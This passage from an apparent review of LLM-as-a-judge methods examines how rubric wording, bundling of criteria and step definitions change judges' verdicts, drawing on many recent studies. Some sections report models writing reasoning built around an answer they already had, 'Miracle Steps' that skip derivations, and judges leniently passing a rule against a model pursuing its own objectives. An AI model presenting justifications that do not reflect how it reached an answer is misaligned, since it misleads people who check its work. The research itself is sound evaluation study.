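The examples so far assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If they differ, the order of the models can reverse. Suppose model A tends to express doubt indirectly, such as "the records are patchy here", and the judge's sensitivity on its answers under the strict rubric is only 0.35. The judge then reports 11.2% for model A and 12.8% for model B. The order can also reverse under the loose rubric. If model B habitually uses "probably" and the judge's specificity on its answers falls to 0.70, the judge reports 43.0% for model B and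 39.0% for model A. An evaluator can calculate the true rates from the reported ones, but only with error rates measured separately for each model.

### Four prompts for the same label

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a much larger effect of wording in a real experiment. They tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The questions covered school maths, general knowledge and harder reasoning puzzles, and the experiment produced 21,238 labelled continuations.

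One of their examples concerns someone who has five apples and buys three more. The inserted error changes three to seven, so the total becomes 12. The model can respond in three ways:

| Label | What the model does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent bypass | Carries on with the correct reasoning as if the error were not there | 8 |
| Self-correction | Points out that the problem says three, not seven, and recovers | 8 |
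| Error propagation | Continues from the wrong total | 12 |

An answer key is usually enough to identify error propagation, because the final answer is wrong. Silent bypass and self-correction both end in the right answer, so a judge has to decide from the text whether the model noticed the error.

Jia and Mu had a judge, Claude Haiku, label the 15,336 continuations without error propagation under four prompts. The judge labelled 4.0% of them as silent bypass under a prompt called "strict bypass" and 89.2% under one called "strict correction". When two labels divide a fixed set of cases, a rubric that is strict about one is loose about the other.

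Error propagation stayed at 27.8% of all continuations under every prompt, but only because the re-labelling left those cases out. The constant share therefore doesn't show how stable the label would be if a judge had to assign it. Earlier in the project, a simple rule based on keywords and answer matching had put error propagation at 43.0%, before Jia and Mu replaced the rule with the judge.

Two people labelled 500 continuations, without seeing the existing labels, to test which prompt came closest to human judgment. They agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. On the 419 cases that the four prompts also covered, the strict-correction prompt matched the human consensus 84.2% of the time. The original prompt, which Jia and Mu had used for their main results, matched it 63.0% of the time, the "reference-sensitive" prompt 48.7%, and the strict-bypass prompt 20.3%.

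These percentages come from a deliberately difficult sample, in which the prompts disagreed on 300 of the 500 cases. The annotators also used Jia and Mu's definition, which counts self-correction only if the continuation shows that the model detected the error, so the study identifies the prompt that best fits that definition. A broader definition could have favored a different prompt.

Most of the original prompt's errors were silent bypasses labeled as self-correction. Of the 119 sampled cases it had labeled self-correction, the annotators called 86 silent bypass. Jia and Mu suspect the cause was a clause that told the judge to count a correction even when the model used the right value without mentioning the error. In one borderline case, the inserted step claimed that "not true" evaluates to "true", and the model went on to use the correct value without comment. This counts as self-correction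 under the clause but as silent bypass under the annotators' definition.

The clause is a plausible cause, but it doesn't fit all the data. It describes this kind of correction as common in maths, yet the self-correction rate in the original labels was only 1.6% on the school maths questions and zero on the true-or-false logic puzzles. Either the judge applied the clause unevenly, or something else produced much of the excess.

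The human annotators also found errors in the error-propagation label, which seemed safest because it relied on an answer key rather than the judge's discretion. They agreed perfectly with one another on which continuations were error propagation, and their consensus matched the study's labels on that point 96.2% of the time. But on the harder reasoning puzzles, they relabelled 14 of 35 sampled error-propagation cases as silent bypass, because the model had answered correctly and the scoring software had misread the answer, often by picking up a stray letter "A".

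### Judging many rules at once

The number of criteria in a request can change how strictly a judge applies each one, even when their wording stays the same. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, checked 500 conversations for violations, first with each rule in a separate request and then with all 57 in one.

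Depending on the judge, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules when the judge checked the full set instead of one rule at a time. Almost all of these changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules.

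A judge's reading of a rule can also change when it is given other rules alongside it. In another case reported by Liao and colleagues, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take the wheel from a much drunker friend, and the chatbot says yes. The judge GPT-OSS-120B treated this advice as encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the rule on illegal behaviour, but described it as encouraging safe behaviour when given all the rules.

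The team also measured how often the overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones, counting the full set as violated if any single rule was. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of that increase is arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of checks, then over 57 independent checks it would wrongly report at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations. The study has no expert labels, so its results don't show whether the separate verdicts are too strict or the joint ones too lenient.

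For some rules, the lenient reading may well be better. Many of the large shifts involved style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational." A judge that sees only this rule may fault any long answer, while one that also sees a rule about being thorough has a reason to excuse it. This argument for leniency is weaker for safety rules, but all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of the rule against a model pursuing its own objectives when they saw it among the other rules.

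When Liao and colleagues required judges to give a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the list. This suggests the judges were not simply losing track of their own verdicts, but had already read the individual rules differently. Requiring the list reduced the conflict with separate verdicts for three judges but increased it for two.

Training Gemma-4-31B to bring its overall verdicts into line with its separate ones worked better, reducing the conflict rate on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The team notes that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid, so somebody has to decide how the rules should be read. Rewriting the rules to reduce ambiguity also helped. The two best rewrites stated which rules take priority and added exemptions. They resolved the conflict in about 18% and 21% of conversations and created a new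 one in 4%.

Verdicts can also change when a shorter list of criteria is checked jointly instead of separately. In the HealthBench experiment by Yu and colleagues, with at most ten criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but only 36% of conversations kept every verdict unchanged. The second figure matters more if the evaluator requires an answer to meet every criterion. Random variation can't explain the changes, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

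In this study, scores shifted in both directions. In one example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged each criterion separately. When it judged them together with a third criterion, the comprehension score rose to 4 and the factual support score fell to 2. The average of the two scores stayed at 3, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed both changes.

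Yu and colleagues treat the verdicts from judging each criterion separately as the standard and train judges to match them. Their comparison with GPT-4.1 only partly supports this. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0%) than together (81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%).

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage in *RUBRICEVAL* for checking one criterion per request instead of the whole list at once. They compared the two methods on a subset of their test, which contains 3,486 verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning first, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 82.2% with one criterion per request and 70.4% with the whole list. Without the explanation, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%.

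The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the team kept only the criteria on which four judges disagreed when they checked complete lists. The judges then checked each of those criteria separately, and where they now agreed, their verdict became the reference label. Two stronger models labeled the remaining cases, and the team dropped any on which those two models disagreed. More than half of the labels came from the separate checks, but the gap also appeared among the cases that the stronger models labeled, so the source of the labels is unlikely to explain all of it. In a check of 160 labels, people agreed with 85%.

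The format of the request also affects how far apart judges' scores are. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers from a small Qwen model. With the whole list of criteria judged at once and no explanations, the scores ranged from 55% under GPT-5.1 to 80% under GPT-4o. With each criterion judged separately and explanations included, they ranged from 62% to 74%, so GPT-5.1's score rose by at least 7 points and GPT-4o's fell by at least 6. Some of a judge's apparent strictness may come from how it handles a long list.

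### Whether judges follow the rubric

A change in wording can have a predictable effect only if the judge follows the rubric. As a partial test of this, Feuer and colleagues checked whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own marks on the criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

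The team fitted a formula that predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ in comparison $i$ from the five marks $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Each $\beta_j$ is the weight of one criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the marks don't explain. The team also tried adding squares and products of the marks, which barely improved the fit. The table shows the share of variance that the better-fitting model leaves unexplained.

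| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to apply the rubric as instructed, but their prompt could also explain the results, because they used it to instruct the judge to decide how much each criterion should matter for the particular task. If one answer is more accurate and the other is better written, a judge could reasonably prefer the accurate one for a tax question and the well-written one for a poem. Both verdicts would follow the instructions. But because the marks would be the same in both cases, a formula with fixed weights would leave part of the difference between the verdicts unexplained.

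Unreadable replies probably account for some of DeepSeek's poor result, since the software turned each of them into "no preference", but they can't account for everything. In one setup, fewer than 1% of QwQ-32B's verdicts were unreadable, yet about 60% of the variance was unexplained. GPT-4o-mini had the same freedom to choose weights and left much less unexplained, so the judges differ in how they reach a verdict. But the method can't separate sensible changes of weight from arbitrary ones. All four judges are also well behind current models.

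In the study, scores on supposedly different criteria moved together, with most rank correlations above .93. This could be a halo effect, but the wide range of models tested may partly explain it. They ranged from a 2022 model with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and the small model's answers were presumably worse in nearly every respect.

Arena-Hard Auto normally converts the verdicts into ratings like those of chess players. After this conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Such a close fit is not surprising. Each rating combines verdicts on 500 questions, which averages out much of the noise, and each set contained at most 12 models, so five adjustable weights could fit their ratings closely. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ratings hide the uncertainty in the individual verdicts, which is a fair warning to anyone who reads only the ratings.

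Jia and Mu's experiment gives more direct evidence that judges respond to a rubric, because Claude Haiku went from 4.0% to 89.2% on the same texts when the wording changed. Their maths results suggest that it still did not apply every clause consistently. An evaluator can remove one source of inconsistency in overall scores by asking the judge only for verdicts on individual criteria and combining them with a fixed formula, as *L2-Bench* does. The evaluator then chooses the weights, and readers can see them.

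## What counts as a computed step

A computed step is a calculation or deduction that an answer carries out and that the question does not already state. Researchers look for such steps to learn how often models reason in writing and whether doing so helps them. A judge given only this definition could label many answers either way.

### One answer in four versions

An invented question asks how many pens Maya has left if she buys 4 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 9 pens. All four replies below give the right answer. Under the strict rule, a reply counts only if it shows an operation with its numbers and its result. Under the middle rule, an intermediate value that the question doesn't give is also enough. Under the loose rule, any explanation given with the answer counts.

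| Reply | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39." | Step | Step | Step |
| "She starts with 48 pens, so 39 are left." | No step | Step | Step |
| "She bought 4 boxes of 12 and gave away 9, so 39 are left." | No step | No step | Step |
| "39" | No step | No step | No step |

If a model gave these replies equally often, the reported rate would be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the rule.

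The second reply includes the number 48, which isn't in the question, but doesn't show the multiplication that produced it. A teacher who gives marks for working might want the strict rule, while a researcher who wants to know whether the reply contains an intermediate result would want the middle one.

The middle rule also has to exclude the final answer. The question doesn't state 39 either, so a bare "39" would otherwise count as a step. Replies like "4 × 12 − 9 = 39" are harder to classify because they turn the story into a calculation without giving an intermediate value. One judge could call this a deduction, and another could call it a repetition of the question's numbers. Both readings are reasonable, so the rubric should include an example showing which one to use.

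### Steps in answers that should have none

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) used a definition close to the middle rule. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. Researchers usually measure the benefit as the model's accuracy with this prompt minus its accuracy when it answers directly. But many models write out their working even when the user asks only for the answer, as *Thinking Inertia* (2026) also describes.

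The team asked 29 open-weight models for final answers without any working. It called a reply long if it ran past 16 tokens, or word pieces, which add up to only a few words. Since a long reply may contain nothing but padding, a judge, Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode off, then read a sample of 2,525 replies. It saw the prompt and the reply, but not the correct answer or the name of the model, and it chose one of three labels:

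- **Intermediate reasoning:** the reply moves toward the answer by at least one step that isn't already in the question. Calculations and deductions count, and so does putting facts together. The step can appear anywhere in the reply and doesn't have to be right.
- **Extra text:** the reply has other words beside the answer, such as a restatement of the question or a remark about the format, but no such step.
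- **Answer only:** the reply has the answer and nothing else.

Under the rubric, repeating numbers, facts or options from the prompt is not a step, so the third pen reply is extra text. The second probably counts as reasoning, although the rubric refers to calculations and deductions and has no rule for a value that appears without its calculation.

On every test set, at most 1% of short replies contained a computed step. The share among long replies varied widely. The last column below gives an approximate share for all replies, calculated from the published figures.

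| Test set | Long replies | Long replies with a step | All replies with a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 43% | 63% | 28% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 32% | 44% | 14% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 37% | 20% | 7% |

An evaluator who treated every long reply as reasoning would report a rate of 43% on GSM8K instead of 28%. On HotpotQA, the reported rate would be about five times too high because the answers are often long names.

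Two people labelled 150 of the same replies without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with one of them on 84% of replies (kappa .71) and with the other on 85% (kappa .72). The two people agreed with each other on 82% (kappa .67). In every pairing, most disagreements were over whether a reply contained reasoning or only extra text.

The judge applied the rule about as well as a person did, but people disagreed with each other on nearly one reply in five. The sample of 150 is also too small for the difference between .67 and .72 to mean much. Ariel and colleagues don't describe the two raters as experts, so the comparison shows how readers apply this rubric, but not whether a maths teacher would apply it the same way. Rerunning the judge would not have exposed the problem, since it gave the same label on 99% of the replies it read twice.

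### How the definition changes measured gains

Chain-of-thought prompting adds less when a model already reasons in its "direct" answers. To measure how much less, the team created a second type of direct answer by writing the opening for the model and cutting the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The team called this the forced baseline, and called the ordinary request for a final answer the requested baseline.

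The most accurate model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on MATH-500 against the requested baseline and 16.0 points against the forced one. When asked for only the answer, it gave long replies to 79% of the questions. The judge read 80 of the model's long replies to maths questions and found a step in every one.

A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. If long replies score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

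$$\text{gain over requested baseline} \approx (1-w)\times\text{gain over forced baseline}$$

where $w$ is the share of long replies. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7. Models differ widely in $w$, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K, so the choice of baseline also affects comparisons between them. Switching from one baseline to the other reversed which of two models gained more in about a fifth of all pairs.

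The formula uses reply length because measuring it doesn't require a judge, but the judge's labels are more informative. On GSM8K, the share of replies the judge labeled as containing a step explained 66% of the variation between models in the gap between their two baselines, while the share of long replies explained 41%. On MATH-500, the figures were 61% and 32%.

The definition of a step can therefore change the estimate of how much a model benefits from reasoning. Suppose a model gains 50 points over its forced baseline. The formula predicts a gain of 28.5 points over the requested baseline if 43% of the model's direct answers count as reasoning, and 36 points if only 28% do. The formula is approximate under either definition. On the same GSM8K questions, replies with a step were 5.9 points less accurate than chain-of-thought answers, and the other replies were 5.5 points less accurate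 than forced ones.

### Counting steps and matching values

Some studies count the steps in a response, which requires a further rule about where one step ends and the next begins. The first pen reply has one step if each sentence counts as a step, and two if each calculation does. The third reply has one sentence and no calculations.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tests whether longer reasoning makes answers worse on questions with no settled answer, such as ethical dilemmas. The study includes software that counts the steps in any response, but its main test doesn't use that count. Instead, Bogdan randomly assigned how much reasoning to request (none, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or no limit) and compared the results by assignment. This design is safer because a model may write more steps on questions it finds hard, so a link between long responses and poor answers could simply reflect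 hard questions.

When the correct solution is known in advance, an evaluator can look for particular results instead of steps in general. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) does this with engineering problems. Each of its 150 templates is a program that generates a problem and computes every intermediate value of a reference solution. The values the question doesn't give are called milestones, and a response's coverage is the share of milestones it reaches. In the pen example, the milestones would be 48 and 39. The first two replies would reach both, and the other two would reach only the final answer.

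Like the middle rule, this definition requires that the question not already state the value. It is stricter because the value must also be correct. For example, "4 × 12 = 46" counts as a step under the rubric of Ariel and colleagues but not under this definition.

Software first searches the response for each milestone, allowing a difference of 0.5% and a change of units. A judge, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, then labels each milestone that the software didn't find as reached, not needed or missing. The judge handled 11% to 24% of milestones, depending on the model. Only "reached" earns credit. When the team tested the judge on 88 values that the responses had not stated, it never labeled one "reached", but it labeled about a quarter "not needed". If "not needed" also earned credit, a response could score well by leaving values out.

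This choice lowers the scores of models that take a shorter route. One problem was to find the vorticity, a measure of local spin, at a point in a flow. The reference solution calculated two derivatives, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracted the second from the first to get 3.9. A model first simplified the expression to 3*x*, then substituted *x* = 1.3 and also got 3.9. The judge reasonably marked the two derivatives as not needed, but the response still scored only one milestone out of three.

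Domain experts checked a sample of the judge's rulings and found errors in both directions. In 15 of 98 readings of "reached" rulings, they did not confirm the ruling. In about a third of their readings of "missing" rulings, the response's method didn't need the value. A low coverage score therefore can't show on its own that a model skipped necessary work. Coverage is better understood as how much of the reference route appears in the response.

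### Fully correct chains and missing derivations

A stricter approach is to judge the whole chain of reasoning and accept it only if nothing is wrong with it. Ai, He and Guo (2026) used this standard in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* to study whether a model that still gets the right answer after its KV cache is compressed can also still justify that answer. The KV cache stores data about the text so far while a model writes, and compression methods save memory by shrinking it, often by discarding parts of it.

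Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, could label a chain correct, wrong, partially correct, not present or unjudgeable. For the main results, the team merged every label except "correct" into one category, "not fully correct". This category includes responses with a wrong formula or an unsupported jump, but also responses with no reasoning at all, such as the bare reply "39" to the pen question would be.

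Across 400 responses, the judge and a graduate-level annotator agreed on the label 94.6% of the time, with a kappa of .89. This is well above the agreement on computed steps in the study by Ariel and colleagues, but the tasks and samples differ, and two categories are usually easier to agree on than three.

One disagreement between the judge and the annotator shows how strict a "fully correct" standard can be. A model estimating a patient's kidney function calculated a body mass index of 48 / 1.63² ≈ 18.13, said this was within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, and still reached the correct final answer. The judge accepted the reasoning, but the annotator rejected it because 18.13 is below 18.5. The division is also slightly off, since the printed numbers give 18.07. Under the rubric of Ariel and colleagues, the response would clearly contain reasoning.

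The strict label showed a large effect of compression that accuracy alone would have understated. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 4.3% of the correct answers from the model Qwen3-8B without compression had a reasoning chain that was not fully correct. Under a compression method called SnapKV, the figure rose to 65.5%, while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 50.0%. The setting was deliberately harsh, since SnapKV kept only 256 tokens' worth of the reasoning, about 2% of a typical AIME trace.

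*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term "Miracle Step" for a jump to a correct result with no valid derivation before it. In one solution, the model failed twice to find a pair of functions, then wrote down the right pair without deriving it. It checked the pair for *n* = 1 and stated that it was correct for all *n*.

Miracle Steps were one of six ways a small Qwen3 model reached right answers through faulty reasoning. Another was numerical coincidence, such as "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The fraction example contains an invalid step that a judge can check, but a Miracle Step leaves out the derivation, so the judge has to notice that it is missing. How much a solution may leave out depends partly on convention, and experts often skip steps in proofs.

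The judge in this study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was stricter than the human annotators, who had university degrees and substantial training in advanced maths. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound and accepted only 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. The judge labelled 45% of these correct answers as resting on faulty reasoning, compared with 35% for the annotators.

### Written, correct or used

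These definitions mix three separate questions: whether a step appears in the text, whether it is correct, and whether the model's answer depended on it. A judge that reads only the text can answer the first if the rubric settles the borderline cases, and can sometimes answer the second, but it can't answer the third.

How reliably a step's correctness can be checked depends on the kind of error. Software can recompute a displayed calculation more reliably than a judge can read it. The arithmetic check by Gull and colleagues flagged at least one calculation in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers, and an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on. Misstated rules are harder to catch. Gull and colleagues changed a rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 sound responses without altering any number. None of the automatic checks flagged the changes, and each of the four judges tested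 marked at most about a third of the altered steps as errors.

Correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer. Among the four models with the lowest accuracy, wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, and up to a quarter of a model's wrong answers contained all of them.

To find out whether an answer depended on a step, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. The forced baseline takes away the model's room to write out its work. On MATH-500, long replies to the ordinary request were correct 38.0% of the time, while forced answers from the same models to the same questions were correct 17.7% of the time. Even if every question answered correctly when forced was also answered correctly at length, more than half of the correct long replies would be to questions the model got wrong when forced.

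This is good evidence that writing helps in general, but it doesn't show which replies it helped. Starting a reply for the model can also have other effects. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long replies to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the team began its answers, an improvement that the absence of written steps can't explain.

Another method is to tamper with the reasoning, as Jia and Mu did by inserting errors. Ai and colleagues added a false statement of the answer to the model's reasoning, for example "The correct answer is 69" when the right answer was 70. On AIME, Qwen3-8B kept its original answer in 92.8% of cases without compression and in 61.6% with SnapKV compression, although with SnapKV it adopted the false answer in only 2.2%. The team sampled responses with some randomness, so a few answers would probably have changed on a rerun anyway. An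 unchanged answer may still depend on the reasoning, because the model may use the rest of the reasoning to reject the false statement.

The compression experiment also shows that the steps a model writes can differ from the ones that produced its answer. Every method started from the same full reasoning, which the uncompressed model had written earlier, and then produced a final response. The team examined 89 SnapKV responses that had a correct answer but a faulty chain, and 94% of them seemed to start from the answer and build a justification around it. The answer probably came from what remained of the earlier reasoning, which a judge reading only the final response would not see.

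Memory is another possible source. The Miracle Steps team asked its model for answers with no working and checked whether the correct one was among its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was there for 83% of the problems that had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those that had produced other kinds of faulty reasoning. This is consistent with the model remembering the answer but failing to reconstruct a derivation. But 64 candidates is a lot, and an answer that is easy to guess would produce the same pattern. The team describes the result as a correlation.

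The amount of working a model shows can also change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. When Gull and colleagues supplied the governing equations with each problem, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini stated more of the milestones, but their accuracy stayed within 5 points. Their evaluation covers only the response, and most of the models they tested also reason in a separate text before responding. Such a model may work out 48 in that text and reply only "39", and a judge would still be right to say that the reply contains no computed step.

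## Where a judge's standard departs from what experts accept

A maths teacher would probably accept "She starts with 48 pens, so 39 are left" as an explanation, although a strict definition of a computed step excludes it for not showing the multiplication. Experts read compressed reasoning like this all the time. Consider two short arguments about whole numbers:

- "*n*² + *n* is always even, because either *n* or *n* + 1 is even."
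- "*n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, because it is prime for every *n* from 0 to 10."

The first argument leaves out the step that *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), which a mathematician easily fills in. The second leaves out every *n* above 10, and its conclusion is false because *n* = 40 gives 41 × 41. A judge told to reject any argument with a missing step would reject both, while one told to accept anything clear and plausible might accept both.

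Mathematicians can tell the two apart partly because they share conventions about what a reader will fill in. These conventions depend on the audience, so a first-year course may require the factorisation even though a research paper wouldn't. Mathematicians have also done the routine steps often enough to trust them, and they know where arguments of a given type tend to fail. A judge may have learned some of this in training, but a rubric that only says "every step must be justified" includes none of it, so the evaluator can't know which conventions the judge will apply.

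### Two rubrics for the same proofs

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with experts on 272 university-level proof problems from ten fields. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts scored each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof with one small oversight scored 0.9 and passed, while a proof with one small but genuine error scored 0.75 and failed.

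Seven judges then scored the proofs under two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed implicit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric imitated undergraduate marking and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics for each problem, and the experts revised them. The experts scored the proofs only under the expert rubric.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The experts' average score was 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.901 for Llama. These models were more lenient than the experts even though the prompt told every judge to act as a "strict academic evaluator". Asking for a pass or fail instead of a score didn't remove the leniency.

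The next table shows how often three of the judges disagreed with the experts under each rubric. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other published results.

| Judge and rubric | Passed, of proofs the experts failed | Failed, of proofs the experts passed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, expert | 74.8% | about 2.5% | 90.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, course | 72.1% | 3.4% | about 89% |
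| GPT-5.2 Pro, expert | 38.0% | about 9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, course | 34.4% | 11.0% | about 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3, expert | 39.6% | 12.3% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, course | 35.1% | 16.1% | about 68% |

Under the expert rubric, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but partly because its wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. It failed about one in eight of the proofs that the experts passed and passed two in five of those they failed.

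The course rubric lowered all three judges' pass rates by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from .69 to .67. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a judge's own standard of mathematical correctness largely overrides its instructions.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the experts never used the course rubric. A judge that followed it perfectly would have moved away from their scores, and we can't tell how far. The two rubrics also overlap heavily. One problem asks for a proof that a path exists through a series of large sets of points in a well-connected network. The standard proof shows that at least one point in the last set is reachable, then traces the path back. The expert rubric gives full marks if the tracing step is only implied, while the course rubric requires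 it to be written out. But a proof that omits this step can still get a passing score of 0.9 under either rubric.

Even a judge that followed the rubric perfectly might therefore have changed few verdicts. Jia and Mu's four prompts had a much larger effect, but they set the boundary between two labels at very different points. *QEDBENCH* shows that this particular change of rubric had little effect, but it doesn't show that the judges ignored the change.

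### Judges that want more on the page

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides a clearer example of excess strictness. It examined 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer. The judge had the problem, the rubric and the instructor's solution.

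The graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric category for solution quality 86.7% of the time. The judge matched the graduate assistant 67.3% of the time and the undergraduate 62.7%. The gap was widest on the last part, where the assistants agreed on 28 of 30 answers and the judge agreed with each of them on only 10.

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The judge, by contrast, often found a real error but put it in a harsher category than the assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course's conventions let them skip, and for taking a different approach from the instructor's. Later parts built on earlier ones, so a grader also had to decide how far to forgive a mistake that carried over.

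This result comes from one question in one course, marked by a small model that is now old. Mahinpei and colleagues describe the reasons for the disagreements but don't count how often each occurred, so it is unclear what share of the disagreements came from skipped steps. Still, the assistants knew what students in this course could leave out, and such conventions are often not written down.

Judges can also be too strict about short factual answers. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, and the agency's official replies. They used GPT-4o both to answer such questions and to judge the answers. The judge was told to compare each answer with the official reply and return 1 if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive", or 0 if not.

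Two of the paper's authors rated the same answers. The next table compares their ratings with the judge's, as shares of all answers.

| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of about .74, compared with .88 between the two humans. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer the humans had accepted, even though the judge was the same model that wrote the answers.

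Chae and colleagues attribute some of these rejections to answers that were right but not specific enough, and others to answers with more detail than a short official reply. Both kinds of rejection could happen if the judge treats any difference from the official reply as a fault. The phrase "sufficiently comprehensive" doesn't specify which differences matter.

The raters weren't legal experts, although they had the official replies and the relevant regulations. The result shows that the judge was stricter than careful lay readers. A fire-safety lawyer might agree with the judge on some of the vaguer answers, since a missing exception can change what a building owner has to install.

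### Judges that accept too much

The most extreme leniency comes from a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in an invented case. The official examining committee marked the drafts out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked them using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

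| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

All three drafts failed by the committee's marks but passed comfortably by GPT-4o's. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks wouldn't correct this, because they exceeded the committee's by amounts ranging from 51 points for GPT-4.1's draft to 77 for Bielik's. GPT-4o also ranked Claude's draft first, while the committee preferred GPT-4.1's.

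The criterion for legal provisions was whether the draft relied on laws that exist, apply to the case and are needed to decide it. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist and real articles applied to the wrong issue. A made-up article number looks real to anyone who doesn't look it up. According to Karp and colleagues, the drafts at first seemed legally sound even to the committee, which found the faults on closer reading. On style and language, which a reader can judge from the text alone, GPT-4o gave each draft 8 points out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

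Three drafts and one judge are too few to estimate how lenient such judges usually are. But the judge gave 28 to each of the three drafts that the committee scored 0, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the committee's reasons are specific enough to check.

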